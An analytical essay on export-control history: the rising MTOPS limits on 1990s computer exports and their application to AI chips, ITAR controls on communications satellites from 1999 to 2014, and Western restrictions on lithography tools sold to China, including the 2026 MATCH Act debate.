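To test the first premise, they asked people who did such work how powerful a computer they needed at minimum. For the third, they estimated the most powerful computer that governments could not realistically keep from a determined buyer. Export controls can keep a task out of a buyer's reach only while the task requires a more powerful computer than that. The gap shrinks as commercial machines get faster and better algorithms reduce the computing a task needs. Engineers could already design the F-22 fighter, for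 example, on a machine less powerful than a supercomputer.

Some computers are easier to control than others. A manufacturer can keep track of a dozen machines but not tens of thousands, and companies' estimates of where tracking becomes difficult ranged from about 200 units to several thousand. Small machines are harder to control because they are easy to move and need no special cooling or power supply. Cheaper machines are also harder to control because they have a larger market. Many university and corporate departments could buy a computer for less than about $500,000 on their own authority, and machines in that range often went through dealers, so the manufacturer might never learn who the final customer was. Resale weakens control further. One maker of high-end machines reported that customers removed half of them within four years, after which it could easily lose track of them.

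Foreign availability also limits how low export thresholds can usefully be set. If a country of concern can build a computer, or buy it from a supplier outside the controls, blocking Western sales of equivalent machines does not deny the country that computing power.

By 1995 the hardest machines to control were those that customers could enlarge themselves. Silicon Graphics sold a two-processor computer for $128,000 and the full 18-processor version for $1.2 million. A buyer could start with the smaller machine, which needed no special licence, and add processor boards later without telling the company. Goodman and colleagues assumed that such a model became uncontrollable about two years after its launch, once many were in use and a second-hand market had formed. They conceded that one year might be more accurate for some models, since workstation makers often sold 70 to 90% of a model's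 lifetime total within two years.

Joining computers into a cluster raised a similar problem, but clusters were not used to set the floor for export controls because the networks between workstations were 10 to 100 times worse than a large machine's internal connections in both bandwidth and delay. Clusters did well on work that splits into independent pieces, such as image analysis, but poorly on weather prediction, where the processors must constantly exchange results.

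### Why the limit had to rise

In mid-1995 the fastest computer whose export could not be effectively controlled was rated at about 4,200 MTOPS. Goodman and colleagues found one group of military tasks that needed about 7,000, including some radar processing and the development of underwater sound sensors, and another that needed 10,000 or more, including military weather forecasting. The legal limit was 1,500, so exporters needed licences for machines rated between 1,500 and 4,200 even though a determined buyer could obtain them without one. Raising the limit to just under 7,000 would have put very few additional military uses within buyers' reach.

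They expected the fastest uncontrollable computer to reach 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997. Export controls could then no longer protect the first group of tasks, and a limit of 7,000 would again cover machines that anyone could get. To protect the second group without pointless licensing, the government would have to move the limit to between 7,500 and 10,000. They also expected uncontrollable machines to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, after which controls could no longer protect much of the second group either. On this reasoning, raising the limit does not give up control over a military use, because the computers needed for it are already widely available.

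By 1995, export controls on computers protected only a small and shrinking share of military work. Goodman and colleagues found that a great many weapons research tasks needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, and that nobody could any longer withhold the computing needed to design a working nuclear weapon. Some control remained possible because at least 250 installed computers were still above the performance level below which computers could not be controlled.

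The new rules of January 1996 sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan needed no licences, while countries such as Iran and Libya could buy almost nothing. China, Russia, India and about 50 others were in the third tier, where the limit then rose quickly. The figures below come from McLoughlin and Fergusson and from reports by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

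| Date | Limit in MTOPS | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Supercomputer definition agreed with Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | The same definition |
| January 1996 | 2,000 military, 7,000 civilian | Third-tier countries |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Third-tier countries, all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | The same |

The limit rose twice more, in July 1999 and February 2000. Between February 1994 and January 2002 it doubled about every 14 months on average. It rose much faster at the end, almost sevenfold in 17 months, because officials were trying to anticipate computers that had not yet reached the market. According to IT World Canada, the case for a limit of 190,000 MTOPS was based mainly on forthcoming machines that could use 32 of Intel's Itanium processors. By 2004 most new desktop computers were rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS,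 so many would have needed a licence for export to China under the 1996 rules.

The separate military limit of 2,000 did not fit the framework, since it was below the level that Goodman and colleagues considered controllable. It relied on sellers knowing who their customers were. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems allegedly sold a computer without a licence to a weapons research institute in Changsha, China. The United States got the computer back that November. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Arzamas-16 reportedly evaded the rules to obtain 16 IBM computers, and moved them to a commercial centre in 1999 after two years of negotiation. Officials could evidently undo some of the sales they discovered.

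### What GAO and other critics said

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticised the basis for the 1996 increase, arguing that Goodman and colleagues lacked evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and had not assessed how countries of concern could use them. The second criticism is stronger. Goodman and colleagues had about three months for the study, relied on American users to say how much computing a task required, and admitted that they had not reviewed military uses comprehensively. Their case on controllability was better, since they had sales figures, prices and manufacturers' own accounts of what they could track. But nobody could determine by measurement how much enforcement effort was worthwhile.

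In a sequel, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Homer concluded that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker than before. They struggled to find tasks that were extremely important, that a country of concern would pursue effectively, and that still needed a computer whose export could be controlled. GAO later noted their conclusion that neither they nor the government knew enough to say which countries could use such machines productively.

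GAO went further in *Export Controls* (2000), calling the whole system ineffective because people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the limit of 28,000. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, said that engineers in China and India had the skill to build such clusters, but that running one was harder than assembling it because, without a manufacturer's software, the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. Large integrated machines were therefore still useful, but clusters had made a single machine's MTOPS rating a poor guide to what a country could compute.

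GAO also objected to the later increases. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found that the President's report on the January 2001 increase acknowledged clustering but did not address all the significant military uses at the new level. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) asked for a more thorough analysis of the rise to 190,000. A better justification for each number would have made the policy more accountable but would not have stopped anyone from building a cluster.

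Companies, by contrast, complained that the limits rose too slowly. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before selling computers above 2,000 MTOPS to third-tier countries. Any increase in that threshold took effect only six months after the President had justified it to Congress. The increase to 28,000 MTOPS announced in August 2000 therefore applied to the notification rule only from February 2001, when the President had already announced another increase.

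In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser group of countries that succeeded CoCom, replaced MTOPS with a measure that counts only calculations on high-precision numbers. The United States adopted it by mid-2006.

### Foreign availability as a legal test

The 1997 law also made foreign availability a formal test. Each time the President raised the limit, he had to report how widely available computers between the old and new limits were from other countries, what military uses they might have, and how American security would be affected. Dallas notes in *Rethinking Export Controls* that considering foreign availability was already an old principle in export control.

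In these years, however, the test counted a computer as foreign if an Indian or Chinese company had assembled it, even though nearly all the leading processors came from American companies or their licensees. The Itanium processors behind the 2002 increase were also American. Much of the foreign supply thus depended on American parts, and the United States could in principle have used this chokepoint by restricting their export. But a new processor cost billions of dollars to develop and manufacture, and only the markets for personal computers and workstations were large enough to recover the money, so restrictions would have damaged the industry on which the chokepoint depended.

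### How far the framework fits AI chips

Today's American rules restrict the processor itself by setting performance limits on AI chips. They also reach many suppliers outside the United States, as Steinfeld explains in *Chips, China and Choke Points*, because they can cover foreign-made goods produced with American technology. Few factories can make advanced AI chips, so a country that cannot buy the chips has much more trouble making them than India had assembling the Param.

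By most of the other tests from 1995, AI chips are less controllable than the computers of that time. They are small, suppliers sell them in large numbers, and a new owner can install them in another server. But the quantity a user needs favours control. A weapons laboratory in the 1990s might have needed only one fast computer, so a single illegal sale could defeat the policy, whereas the developer of a large AI model needs thousands of chips, so smuggling matters only on a much larger scale.

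Lewis, in *H200*, recalls that buyers got around the MTOPS limits by combining chips slow enough to escape control. AI developers also routinely train models on many chips at once. Suppose the rules allow only chips with a third of the speed of the best ones, and the larger cluster wastes a quarter of its capacity on communication. Four permitted chips would then replace one forbidden chip. The buyer pays for more hardware, electricity and networking, but can still do the work if enough permitted chips are on sale. A speed limit on single chips therefore holds a developer back only if slower chips are also scarce, or if their connections are too slow for them to work well together.

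The framework also needs a list of tasks with known minimum computing requirements, and AI has no settled list. Steinfeld describes the rules as aiming to hamper AI, supercomputing and advanced weapons broadly. That aim may be reasonable, but it gives officials no figure like the 7,000 MTOPS of 1995 for judging when a limit no longer protects anything. Better algorithms can also reduce the computing a task needs, so a fixed legal limit may lose its effect even if the chips that China can buy or make stay the same.

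## Communications satellites: controls tightened in 1999 and loosened in 2014

While the US government was loosening its limits on computer exports in the late 1990s, Congress tightened those on commercial communications satellites. From March 1999 American companies had to export satellites under the same rules as weapons, and most of those rules stopped applying to them in November 2014. American makers lost a large share of the world market in the early years of the stricter rules, and many in the industry blamed the rules. The case is an imperfect test of whether lifting a control also undoes its effects, because the American share recovered before the reform and the ban on sales to China stayed in place after it.

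### Why Congress acted

The State Department licenses exports of weapons on its Munitions List under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department licenses dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses, under looser rules. Satellites had mostly counted as munitions since 1976 (Hoffner 2020, *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*). In 1996, the government moved licensing of commercial communications satellites to the Commerce Department.

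That same year, a Chinese Long March rocket failed while carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Space Systems/Loral. An insurance broker wanted an explanation before it would cover more launches, so the Chinese launch company set up a review committee that included engineers from Loral and Hughes, another American satellite maker, but no US officials. The engineers disputed the Chinese account of the failure and pointed to two other possible causes. The Defense Department concluded that they had very likely led China to the real fault. This worried Congress because rockets and ballistic missiles share much of their technology.

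Hughes and Loral paid heavy fines for an offence concerning the rocket, which their export licences had never covered, but several members of Congress blamed the looser rules for satellites. A defence law passed in 1998 put satellites back on the Munitions List from March 15, 1999, and took away the President's power to remove them. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) notes that the law treated no other dual-use product this way.

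### What the listing meant for a buyer

Classifying satellites as munitions meant that every part of them was also a munition, down to a simple bolt. Chao (2009), who had co-chaired a study of the rules, told Congress that people involved in drafting the law had not intended this. The rules also applied to American parts abroad. A European satellite containing even one listed American part came under ITAR, according to the law firm Milbank's *ITAR Reform a Work in Progress*. Its owner needed American consent to resell it or send it to another country for launch. No other country controlled re-exports of satellites in this way.

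An American satellite maker needed approval to discuss technical performance with a foreign customer, arrange insurance in London, ship the satellite to a foreign launch site or help foreign staff operate it. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* adds that Congress had 30 days to consider each sale, but that sales often waited months before reaching Congress.

Slow licensing lost American space companies more foreign sales than licence refusals did. For the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), the Commerce Department surveyed 202 American space companies and business units. The State Department had denied less than 1% of their licence applications between 2003 and 2006, but respondents reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales because of ITAR, mainly through slow processing. The loss was equal to about 17% of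 the foreign sales they did make.

Some customers stopped buying American satellites. By early 2006, Chinese operators had placed at least six orders with European and Israeli companies after the controls tightened, and none for satellites subject to the American rules. Arabsat, which usually bought from Lockheed Martin, ordered two satellites from the European company Astrium in 2003, mainly because it feared licensing delays. Telesat Canada also chose Astrium for one of its satellites.

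### The "ITAR-free" satellites

In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space, which later became part of the Franco-Italian company Thales Alenia Space, began advertising a version of its Spacebus 4000 satellite as "ITAR-free". Satellites outside the American rules could fly on Chinese Long March rockets, and the first did so in April 2005. Over about a decade, Long March rockets launched roughly half a dozen Thales satellites and electronics payloads, according to the trade newspaper SpaceNews. APT Satellite of Hong Kong ordered one of these satellites, Apstar 7, for €128.5 million to replace a Loral satellite that China had launched in 1997.

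The State Department began investigating the satellites' parts in 2008. By 2013 Thales could no longer send Turkmenistan's first communications satellite to China for launch, so it booked an American Falcon 9 rocket instead. Thales at first accused the department of listing ever more trivial components to block sales to China. SpaceNews reported that Thales reversed itself in August 2013 and said American suppliers had been wrongly classifying munitions parts as commercial since about 2000. The department cleared Thales of any violation. Some of the suppliers, including Aeroflex of New York, later paid fines.

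The satellites had therefore contained controlled American parts all along. India, by contrast, could legally buy the Western processors for its Param computer. Thales would have had to invest long-term to replace its remaining American parts, and it had little reason to do so for half a dozen orders in ten years.

These sales can explain only a small part of the American decline. Robert Dickman of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics told the U.S. House of Representatives in written answers in 2009 that he knew of six cases in which a buyer had cited "ITAR-free" as the deciding reason for choosing a foreign satellite. He thought the rules did more harm to American component makers, because foreign satellite builders were openly looking for other suppliers.

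### How far the American share fell

The Air Force Research Laboratory measured the American share in three ways. Geostationary satellites, in the last row, stay above one point on the equator and are usually large and expensive.

| What is counted | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from commercial and government satellites | 63% (1996–1998) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–1998) | 79% | 65% |
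| Geostationary ones only | 72% (1994–1998) | 66% | 62% |

The Space Review counted commercial communications satellites separately and found a steeper fall, from an average of 83% before 1999 to 50% afterwards. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, also examined the question in its 2008 study, *Health of the U.S. Space Industrial Base*. Young (2009), another co-chair, told Congress that the American share was steadily declining. But the CSIS group drew on the Commerce Department's survey, so its finding does not independently confirm the laboratory's.

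The fall was between 10 and 33 percentage points, depending on the measure. The count of all launches overstates the early American lead, because American companies supplied most of the many small satellites launched in the late 1990s for networks such as Iridium and Globalstar. The revenue figure includes government satellites, which countries often buy from domestic companies for reasons unrelated to export rules. The geostationary count, which shows the smallest fall, is the best guide to competition for commercial customers.

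Much of the decline also came too early for the 1999 law to have caused it. Satellite makers book revenue at launch, typically 20 to 30 months after the order, so customers had ordered most of the satellites launched between 1999 and 2001 before the rules changed. By that period, 6 of the 10 points lost in the geostationary count and 11 of the 21 lost in revenue were already gone. The new rules could still have delayed or stopped an existing order, but they could hardly have influenced the original choice of supplier.

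The same delay between order and launch affects the starting point. Customers ordered most of the satellites launched between 1996 and 1998 while satellites were still on the Munitions List, so American companies won a large share under the older version of the same controls. Hoffner asks why Europe did not invest more in satellites at that time if the controls were such a strong incentive. One possible answer is that the listing did American companies little harm while their foreign competitors were weak, and more once those competitors could offer comparable satellites.

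Hoffner's main evidence against the usual account is that the American share of revenue recovered. It was already returning to its earlier level by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, higher than before the 1999 law. This shows that the controls alone could not keep the share down, but they may still have done harm, since the share might have been even higher without them. The figures also include government satellites, so American military orders may account for part of the recovery.

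### Other explanations for the fall

The most obvious alternative explanation for the lost American share is the collapse of the telecommunications boom. Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, and Teledesic cancelled a large planned network. But the laboratory's figures show that world revenue from making satellites hardly changed, averaging about $10.4 billion a year in 1996–1998 and $10.2 billion in 2002–2006, while American revenue fell from $6.6 billion to $4.2 billion. The slump can explain the lost share only if it hurt American makers more than others. It probably did, since the failed networks were American and had bought mostly from American companies. The slump explains less of the fall in the geostationary count, which excludes those networks.

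Satellites were also becoming larger and lasting longer, so operators needed fewer of them, according to a forecast reported in Satellite Today's *Study* (2007). But that would have cut orders everywhere, and does not explain why customers in particular would switch to European makers.

Exchange rates fit the timing better. The euro averaged about $0.90 in 2000 and 2001, when operators were ordering many of the satellites launched in the following years. According to figures from SpaceNews, the €128.5 million Apstar 7 contract was priced at $188 million, using a rate of about $1.46. At the earlier rate, it would have been about $116 million. The real difference was smaller, because European makers also bought American parts in dollars. Still, the weak euro could have helped them win orders around 2000, and its rise later in the decade could have helped American companies recover.

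Alcatel and the Italian group Finmeccanica combined their space businesses in 2005, after Alcatel's market share had already doubled from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004, so that merger does not explain the gain. The effect of state support is harder to separate from that of the controls. France part-owned Alcatel, and American companies often complained in the Commerce Department's survey that European customers preferred European products. Some also said that the European Space Agency was paying companies to develop substitutes for American parts, partly to avoid ITAR. If so, those subsidies were partly an effect of the controls.

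In the survey, companies estimated that the controls cost them $2.35 billion in sales over four years. That is $588 million a year, or about 6% of world revenue from making satellites. If all those sales had been satellites, the controls would account for about 6 of the 21 percentage points lost in revenue share, but many were parts and services. The Space Review put satellite makers' losses since 1999 at between $2.5 billion and $6 billion. Spread over about seven years, that is equivalent to 4 to 8 points.

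On these figures, the controls caused between a fifth and two-fifths of the fall in revenue share. Both estimates may be too high because they rely on people in the industry, who wanted looser rules and could easily blame the controls for a sale lost on price. They may also be too low, because companies could not count foreign buyers who never asked them for an offer. About a quarter seems reasonable, and the timing of the fall makes more than half unlikely.

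### The reform and what came after

In their 2012 assessment, the Departments of Defense and State told Congress that buyers could get comparable commercial satellites from other countries, so treating them as weapons brought no noticeable security benefit. The departments still wanted some control, because a country with little experience in space could use such satellites for basic military communications. Congress restored the President's authority at the end of 2012. The State Department published its new rule in May 2014 (Federal Register, 2014), and most of it took effect on November 10.

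Commercial communications satellites and the less capable observation satellites moved to the Commerce Department's list, along with most of their parts. Military and intelligence satellites stayed on the Munitions List. The law firm Wiley explains in *U.S. State and Commerce Departments Reform Export Controls Applicable to Satellites* that a satellite on the Commerce list would generally stay there even if it contained parts from the Munitions List.

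Congress's one condition was that the embargo on China and a few other countries stay the same. No American part, however minor, could go to China, even inside a foreign satellite. Most customers for "ITAR-free" satellites had wanted to use them in China or launch them from there, so the reform did not help them. Hoffner gives this as a main reason the reform had little effect by 2020.

A high American share of revenue after 2017 would be weak evidence that the reform had worked. Most satellites ordered after November 2014 would not have reached orbit until about 2017, and the American share had already passed its 1990s level by then.

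The effects on parts suppliers were probably harder to reverse. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) surveyed American companies and universities about the years 2009 to 2012, when the country's share of satellite revenue was recovering. Even so, 257 of them said the controls had led foreign customers to avoid American products or design them out, and 128 said the controls had helped create foreign competitors. In one case, European engineers had redesigned a star tracker, an instrument that finds a satellite's orientation from the stars, to use French components instead of American ones. One American company complained that such products were then also sold in the United States.

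A European company that has paid to develop and test its own part has little reason to go back to the American one when the paperwork gets easier. Thales's trouble in 2013 shows that European companies were still far from replacing every American part, so this effect was limited.

The controls had mixed results in China. De Selding, in *Globalizing small-satellite supply chain makes US ITAR regulations less relevant*, judges that they completely failed to slow Chinese rocket development, because China's own satellites gave its rocket makers plenty of work, but that they did limit China's sales of launches to other countries. China also developed its own communications satellite, the DFH-4, and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela. When Washington loosened the satellite controls, it did not try to win back Chinese buyers, as it later did with AI chips. Hoffner warned in 2020 that opening the Chinese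 market would have a very different effect from opening it in the 1990s, when China's space programme was at an early stage.

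## Chipmaking machines: denying China lithography tools since 2018

Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV lithography machines, and it has never shipped one to China. Chipmakers therefore can't turn to another supplier, as satellite operators could when they wanted to avoid American export rules and approached a European company. Since the Netherlands blocked the first EUV sale in 2019, the American, Dutch and Japanese governments have extended the restrictions to many older machines. Chinese fabs already had some of these older machines when the restrictions were extended, and they bought hundreds more before the new limits took full effect.

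### How lithography came down to one supplier

American companies led lithography in the 1970s. Perkin-Elmer sold most of the machines that projected circuit patterns onto wafers, and in 1978 GCA introduced the first commercial stepper, which prints finer detail by exposing a wafer one small area at a time. Nikon and Canon overtook both in the 1980s, when Japanese memory makers were building new fabs and buying machines at home. GCA's machines had a reputation for breaking down, and the chip slump of 1985 left the company short of cash. Perkin-Elmer sold its lithography business to another American company, Silicon Valley Group, in 1990. Sematech, the American research consortium, supported GCA with contracts, but GCA's owner closed it in 1993.

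Philips and the equipment maker ASM International started ASML in 1984, and it was still smaller than its Japanese rivals when serious American work on EUV began. In 1997 Intel, AMD and Motorola formed a consortium called EUV LLC, which paid about $250 million for research at three US national laboratories. Intel wanted experienced lithography companies to turn the results into machines. Many in Washington objected to giving publicly developed technology to Nikon and Canon, which had just displaced the American makers. In 1999 the government let ASML join after the company promised to do research and buy parts in the United States. Silicon Valley Group also took part, but ASML bought it in 2001, which left the United States without a large lithography maker.

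ASML delivered its first EUV research machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not sell chips printed with EUV until 2019. For most of that time, the main obstacle was a light source too weak to expose wafers at a useful speed. HK01's *挑戰ASML壟斷？* recounts that Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought ASML shares and paid for some of its research in 2012, and that ASML bought Cymer, the leading light-source maker, a year later. Nikon and Canon gave up on EUV.

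This history differs from that of the typewriter keyboard, where a small early lead decided which layout won. Nikon and Canon were ahead in the 1990s but lost because EUV took so much money and time that only one company finished developing it. Still, the American choice of partners probably affected how many suppliers there are now. If Nikon had been in the consortium, there might be a Japanese EUV machine too, and Washington would have to persuade two governments to withhold the machines from China. ASML also relies on American parts, including light sources from Cymer's plant in San Diego, and this gives the United States a legal claim over its machines today. In 1999 nobody was planning to use the choice of partners or the reliance on American parts against China.

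### Immersion, multipatterning and EUV

A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern of one layer. A lens then shrinks the image onto the wafer. In closely packed lines, the narrowest line the machine can print in one exposure is about k × λ ÷ NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k depends on the fab's skill. It cannot fall below 0.25, and 0.3 is good in practice.

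The better DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. With an NA of 0.93 and a k of 0.3, they print lines about 62 nanometres wide. Immersion machines put a thin layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer, as Kwang and Lee explain in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* The water lets the lens focus a wider cone of light, which raises the NA to 1.35 and narrows the lines to about 43 nanometres.

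That is still too wide for a modern processor. The finest wiring on a "7-nanometre" chip is about 20 nanometres wide (the names of chip generations no longer match any measurement). A fab can reach that width with an immersion machine by using multipatterning. In the simplest version, it prints every second line, etches those lines into the wafer, coats the wafer again and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. Two passes bring 43 nanometres down to about 21, and finer layers need three or four.

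Each pass adds exposures, etching and cleaning, and must line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres. Small losses at each step add up. If a process that would normally yield 80% good chips needs 35 extra steps, and each step spoils 2% of the chips, the yield falls to about 39%. Industry estimates are close to that. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* puts the yield of advanced chips made this way in China at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. Each good chip then costs twice as much, even before counting the cost of the extra steps.

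EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so a machine with an NA of 0.33 prints lines about 12 nanometres wide in one exposure. Producing the light is the hard part. In ASML's machines, a laser hits tiny drops of molten tin about 50,000 times a second and turns them into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror absorbs about 30% of the light, which leaves only 2% after eleven mirrors. ASML therefore needed a very powerful source, about 250 watts, for volume production.

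### The controls from 2018 to 2024

SMIC, China's largest foundry, ordered an EUV machine in 2018. The machine contained too few American parts for US export rules to cover it, so the Trump administration pressured the Dutch government instead. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by amuse on X, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with Prime Minister Mark Rutte, and the Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment. The export licence lapsed in 2019. In December 2020 the United States also barred SMIC from buying American equipment needed only for the most advanced processes (10 nanometres and below).

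The rules of October 7, 2022 went much further. They restricted some chipmaking equipment for all of China and stopped American citizens and residents from helping its advanced fabs. They also changed the principle behind the controls. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by Gregory Allen of CSIS, describes the earlier policy as a sliding scale. China could buy better tools as the world's best tools improved, but with a delay of several years. The Biden administration wanted to keep the limit fixed so that the gap would widen. The limits in the computer controls of the 1990s, by contrast, rose with the market.

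American companies stopped selling restricted tools at once, but their foreign competitors did not. In 2023 Japan began to require licences for 23 types of equipment, and the Netherlands restricted ASML's best immersion machines. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* notes that both countries' rules covered less than the American ones and did not single out China. The United States tightened its own rules that October. In September 2024 the Dutch took over licensing of two somewhat older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which until then had needed American licences. New American rules in December 2024 extended US jurisdiction to more foreign-made tools, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the United States made no substantive change to its chip and equipment controls between then and the spring of 2026.

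Chinese companies used the delays to stock up. China took 26% of ASML's immersion machines in 2022 and 70% in 2024, according to a House committee report described in AFP's *US report says European giant, others sell to Chinese military-linked companies* (2025). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese buyers spent more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that China now has at least 340, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Some of this buying would have happened anyway, because China was expanding its production of older chips. But the size of the increase suggests that announcing restrictions long before enforcing them helped to increase the number of machines in China, which the restrictions were meant to limit.

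### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in Congress on April 2, 2026, to close the gap between American controls and those of US allies. The bill would ban the sale of immersion DUV machines anywhere in China. It also names five Chinese companies (SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC). Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes a version under which officials would normally refuse licences for equipment, spare parts and technical support to any of these companies' plants. No later president could lift these limits alone, because they would be law.

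If the allies do not adopt matching controls in time, the United States would apply its own to their companies through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which covers foreign goods made with American technology. The House version gives the allies 240 days, and the Senate version gives them 150 days plus one extension of up to 90, for the same maximum of 240.

By early December the bill had not passed, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, as the journalist Eastland reported. They had also softened it, so that ASML and others would need American permission to service restricted tools in China, which an earlier text would have banned outright. The Dutch government rejected this compromise on December 4 and said it would look for ways to resist the law if it passed, according to Trading Center's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*.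 A few days earlier the EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, had said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed", according to The Jakarta Post's *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales* (2026). The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that the Trump administration had offered technical comments in November without endorsing the bill.

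ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said a full servicing ban could reduce the company's revenue by 14 to 15%, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). That would be more than €4.5 billion of its 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion. Critics of the bill usually cite only the $1 billion to $1.5 billion in service revenue, so his figure presumably includes machines that Chinese customers would no longer order. China provided a third of ASML's revenue in 2025 but 19% in the first nine months of 2026, so the bill would now cost the company less than it would have a year earlier.

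### Refusing a new tool and restricting an old one

The EUV ban was easy to enforce. Only one company sold the machines, which were very large, and it made a few dozen a year and installed each one itself. China had no EUV machine to take apart, no engineers with years of practice on one, and no production line that depended on the technology. Few products seem more controllable by the tests that Goodman and colleagues applied to computers in 1995, which were size, price, numbers sold and the maker's knowledge of its customers.

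DUV machines also score well on size and price, but hundreds of them are already in China, and a ban on new sales does not affect those. It also does not stop expansion right away, since CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough machines for three years of growth, according to IO+.

Servicing is the remaining means of control, because a lithography machine needs constant calibration and a steady supply of parts from its maker long after the sale. This makes it easier to control than the computers of the 1990s, which ran for years without the seller. American toolmakers are barred from servicing equipment in China's advanced fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are still allowed to. IO+ reports that yields would degrade within 12 to 18 months without ASML's help, and some experts expect the machines to stop working within a year.

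ChinaTalk doubts that the fabs would stop production. Most of the people who maintain these machines are Chinese engineers whom ASML and Tokyo Electron hired locally, and they could do the same job for another employer at a higher salary. Parts are the harder problem, because an immersion machine regularly needs a new laser, and nobody knows whether the bill would stop the usual suppliers, Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton, from providing one. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might provide a substitute, and unauthorised dealers already trade in parts for many tools. A ban would therefore probably lower output and yields without stopping production, and the size of the drop would depend mostly on whether the fabs could get parts.

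A servicing ban could also help China's lithography companies. According to a pseudonymous industry veteran quoted by Hindustan Times, the machines would probably pass to a Chinese lithography company that could hire ASML's local staff, dismantle the machines and study their data. Chinese companies can try this now, but a fab that relies on ASML to keep a machine running has good reason not to let one of ASML's competitors take it apart.

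The softened clause avoids part of this problem, because a fab that might still get service has something to lose. Officials could also permit maintenance on lines that make chips for cars and refuse it at SMIC's advanced plants. Keeping the car-chip lines running matters to buyers everywhere, since China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips. But the same immersion machines can make both kinds of chips, so officials would have to know what each fab is producing.

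### What China can make

The evidence for China's own machines ranges from a phone on sale in shops to reports from a single unnamed source.

| Product | Latest report | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced chip | SMIC's Kirin 9030 Pro, in Huawei phones since late 2025 | High |
| Etching and deposition tools | At or near the level that advanced chips need | Medium |
| Immersion DUV machines | About 5 in 2026 and 20 in 2027 | Medium that production has begun, low that they work well in a fab |
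| EUV light source | Prototype shown in October 2026, rated at just over 15 watts | Medium that it exists, low on its performance |
| EUV machine | Prototype reported in December 2025, no chips made | Medium that it exists, low on any production date |

Kwang and Lee report that the research company SemiAnalysis judged the Kirin 9030 Pro to perform about as well as the chip in a three-year-old flagship Android phone. SMIC also makes Huawei's AI chips on immersion machines. In 2023 Burn Lin, a former TSMC vice president, predicted that SMIC could reach the 5-nanometre generation with the equipment it had. David Dai of the broker Bernstein now thinks Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their circuits any further with these tools.

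The Information reported the news about immersion machines on July 27, 2026. Reuters then identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that had absorbed teams from two other Chinese lithography companies, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. The article's source said that the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. The expected customers, SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, did not respond to questions, so no chipmaker has confirmed receiving one of the machines or using one to make chips for sale.

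An earlier case gives reason for caution. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) announced in 2023 that it would start delivering a machine for 28-nanometre chips. Nearly three years later, Tom's Hardware still found no confirmation that a fab was using SMEE's immersion machine in production.

Even if everything goes to plan, Aishengna will make few machines. ASML makes about 130 comparable machines a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). Five machines are 4% of that. At 20 a year, Aishengna would need 17 years to replace the 340 machines now in China, assuming each did as much work as one of ASML's.

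In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put commercial-scale Chinese production of immersion machines in the mid-2030s, according to ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). The first batch of five untested machines reported in July is not commercial scale, although ChinaTechNews presents the news as an embarrassment for the forecast. Whether the forecast holds depends on how fast output grows after 2027. If output rises by 25% a year from 20 machines, it reaches ASML's 130 in about 2035, much as the forecast implies. If it doubles every year, it passes 130 in 2030. The July report makes an earlier date more likely, and confirmation from a fab that it was running dozens of these machines would be strong evidence against the forecast.

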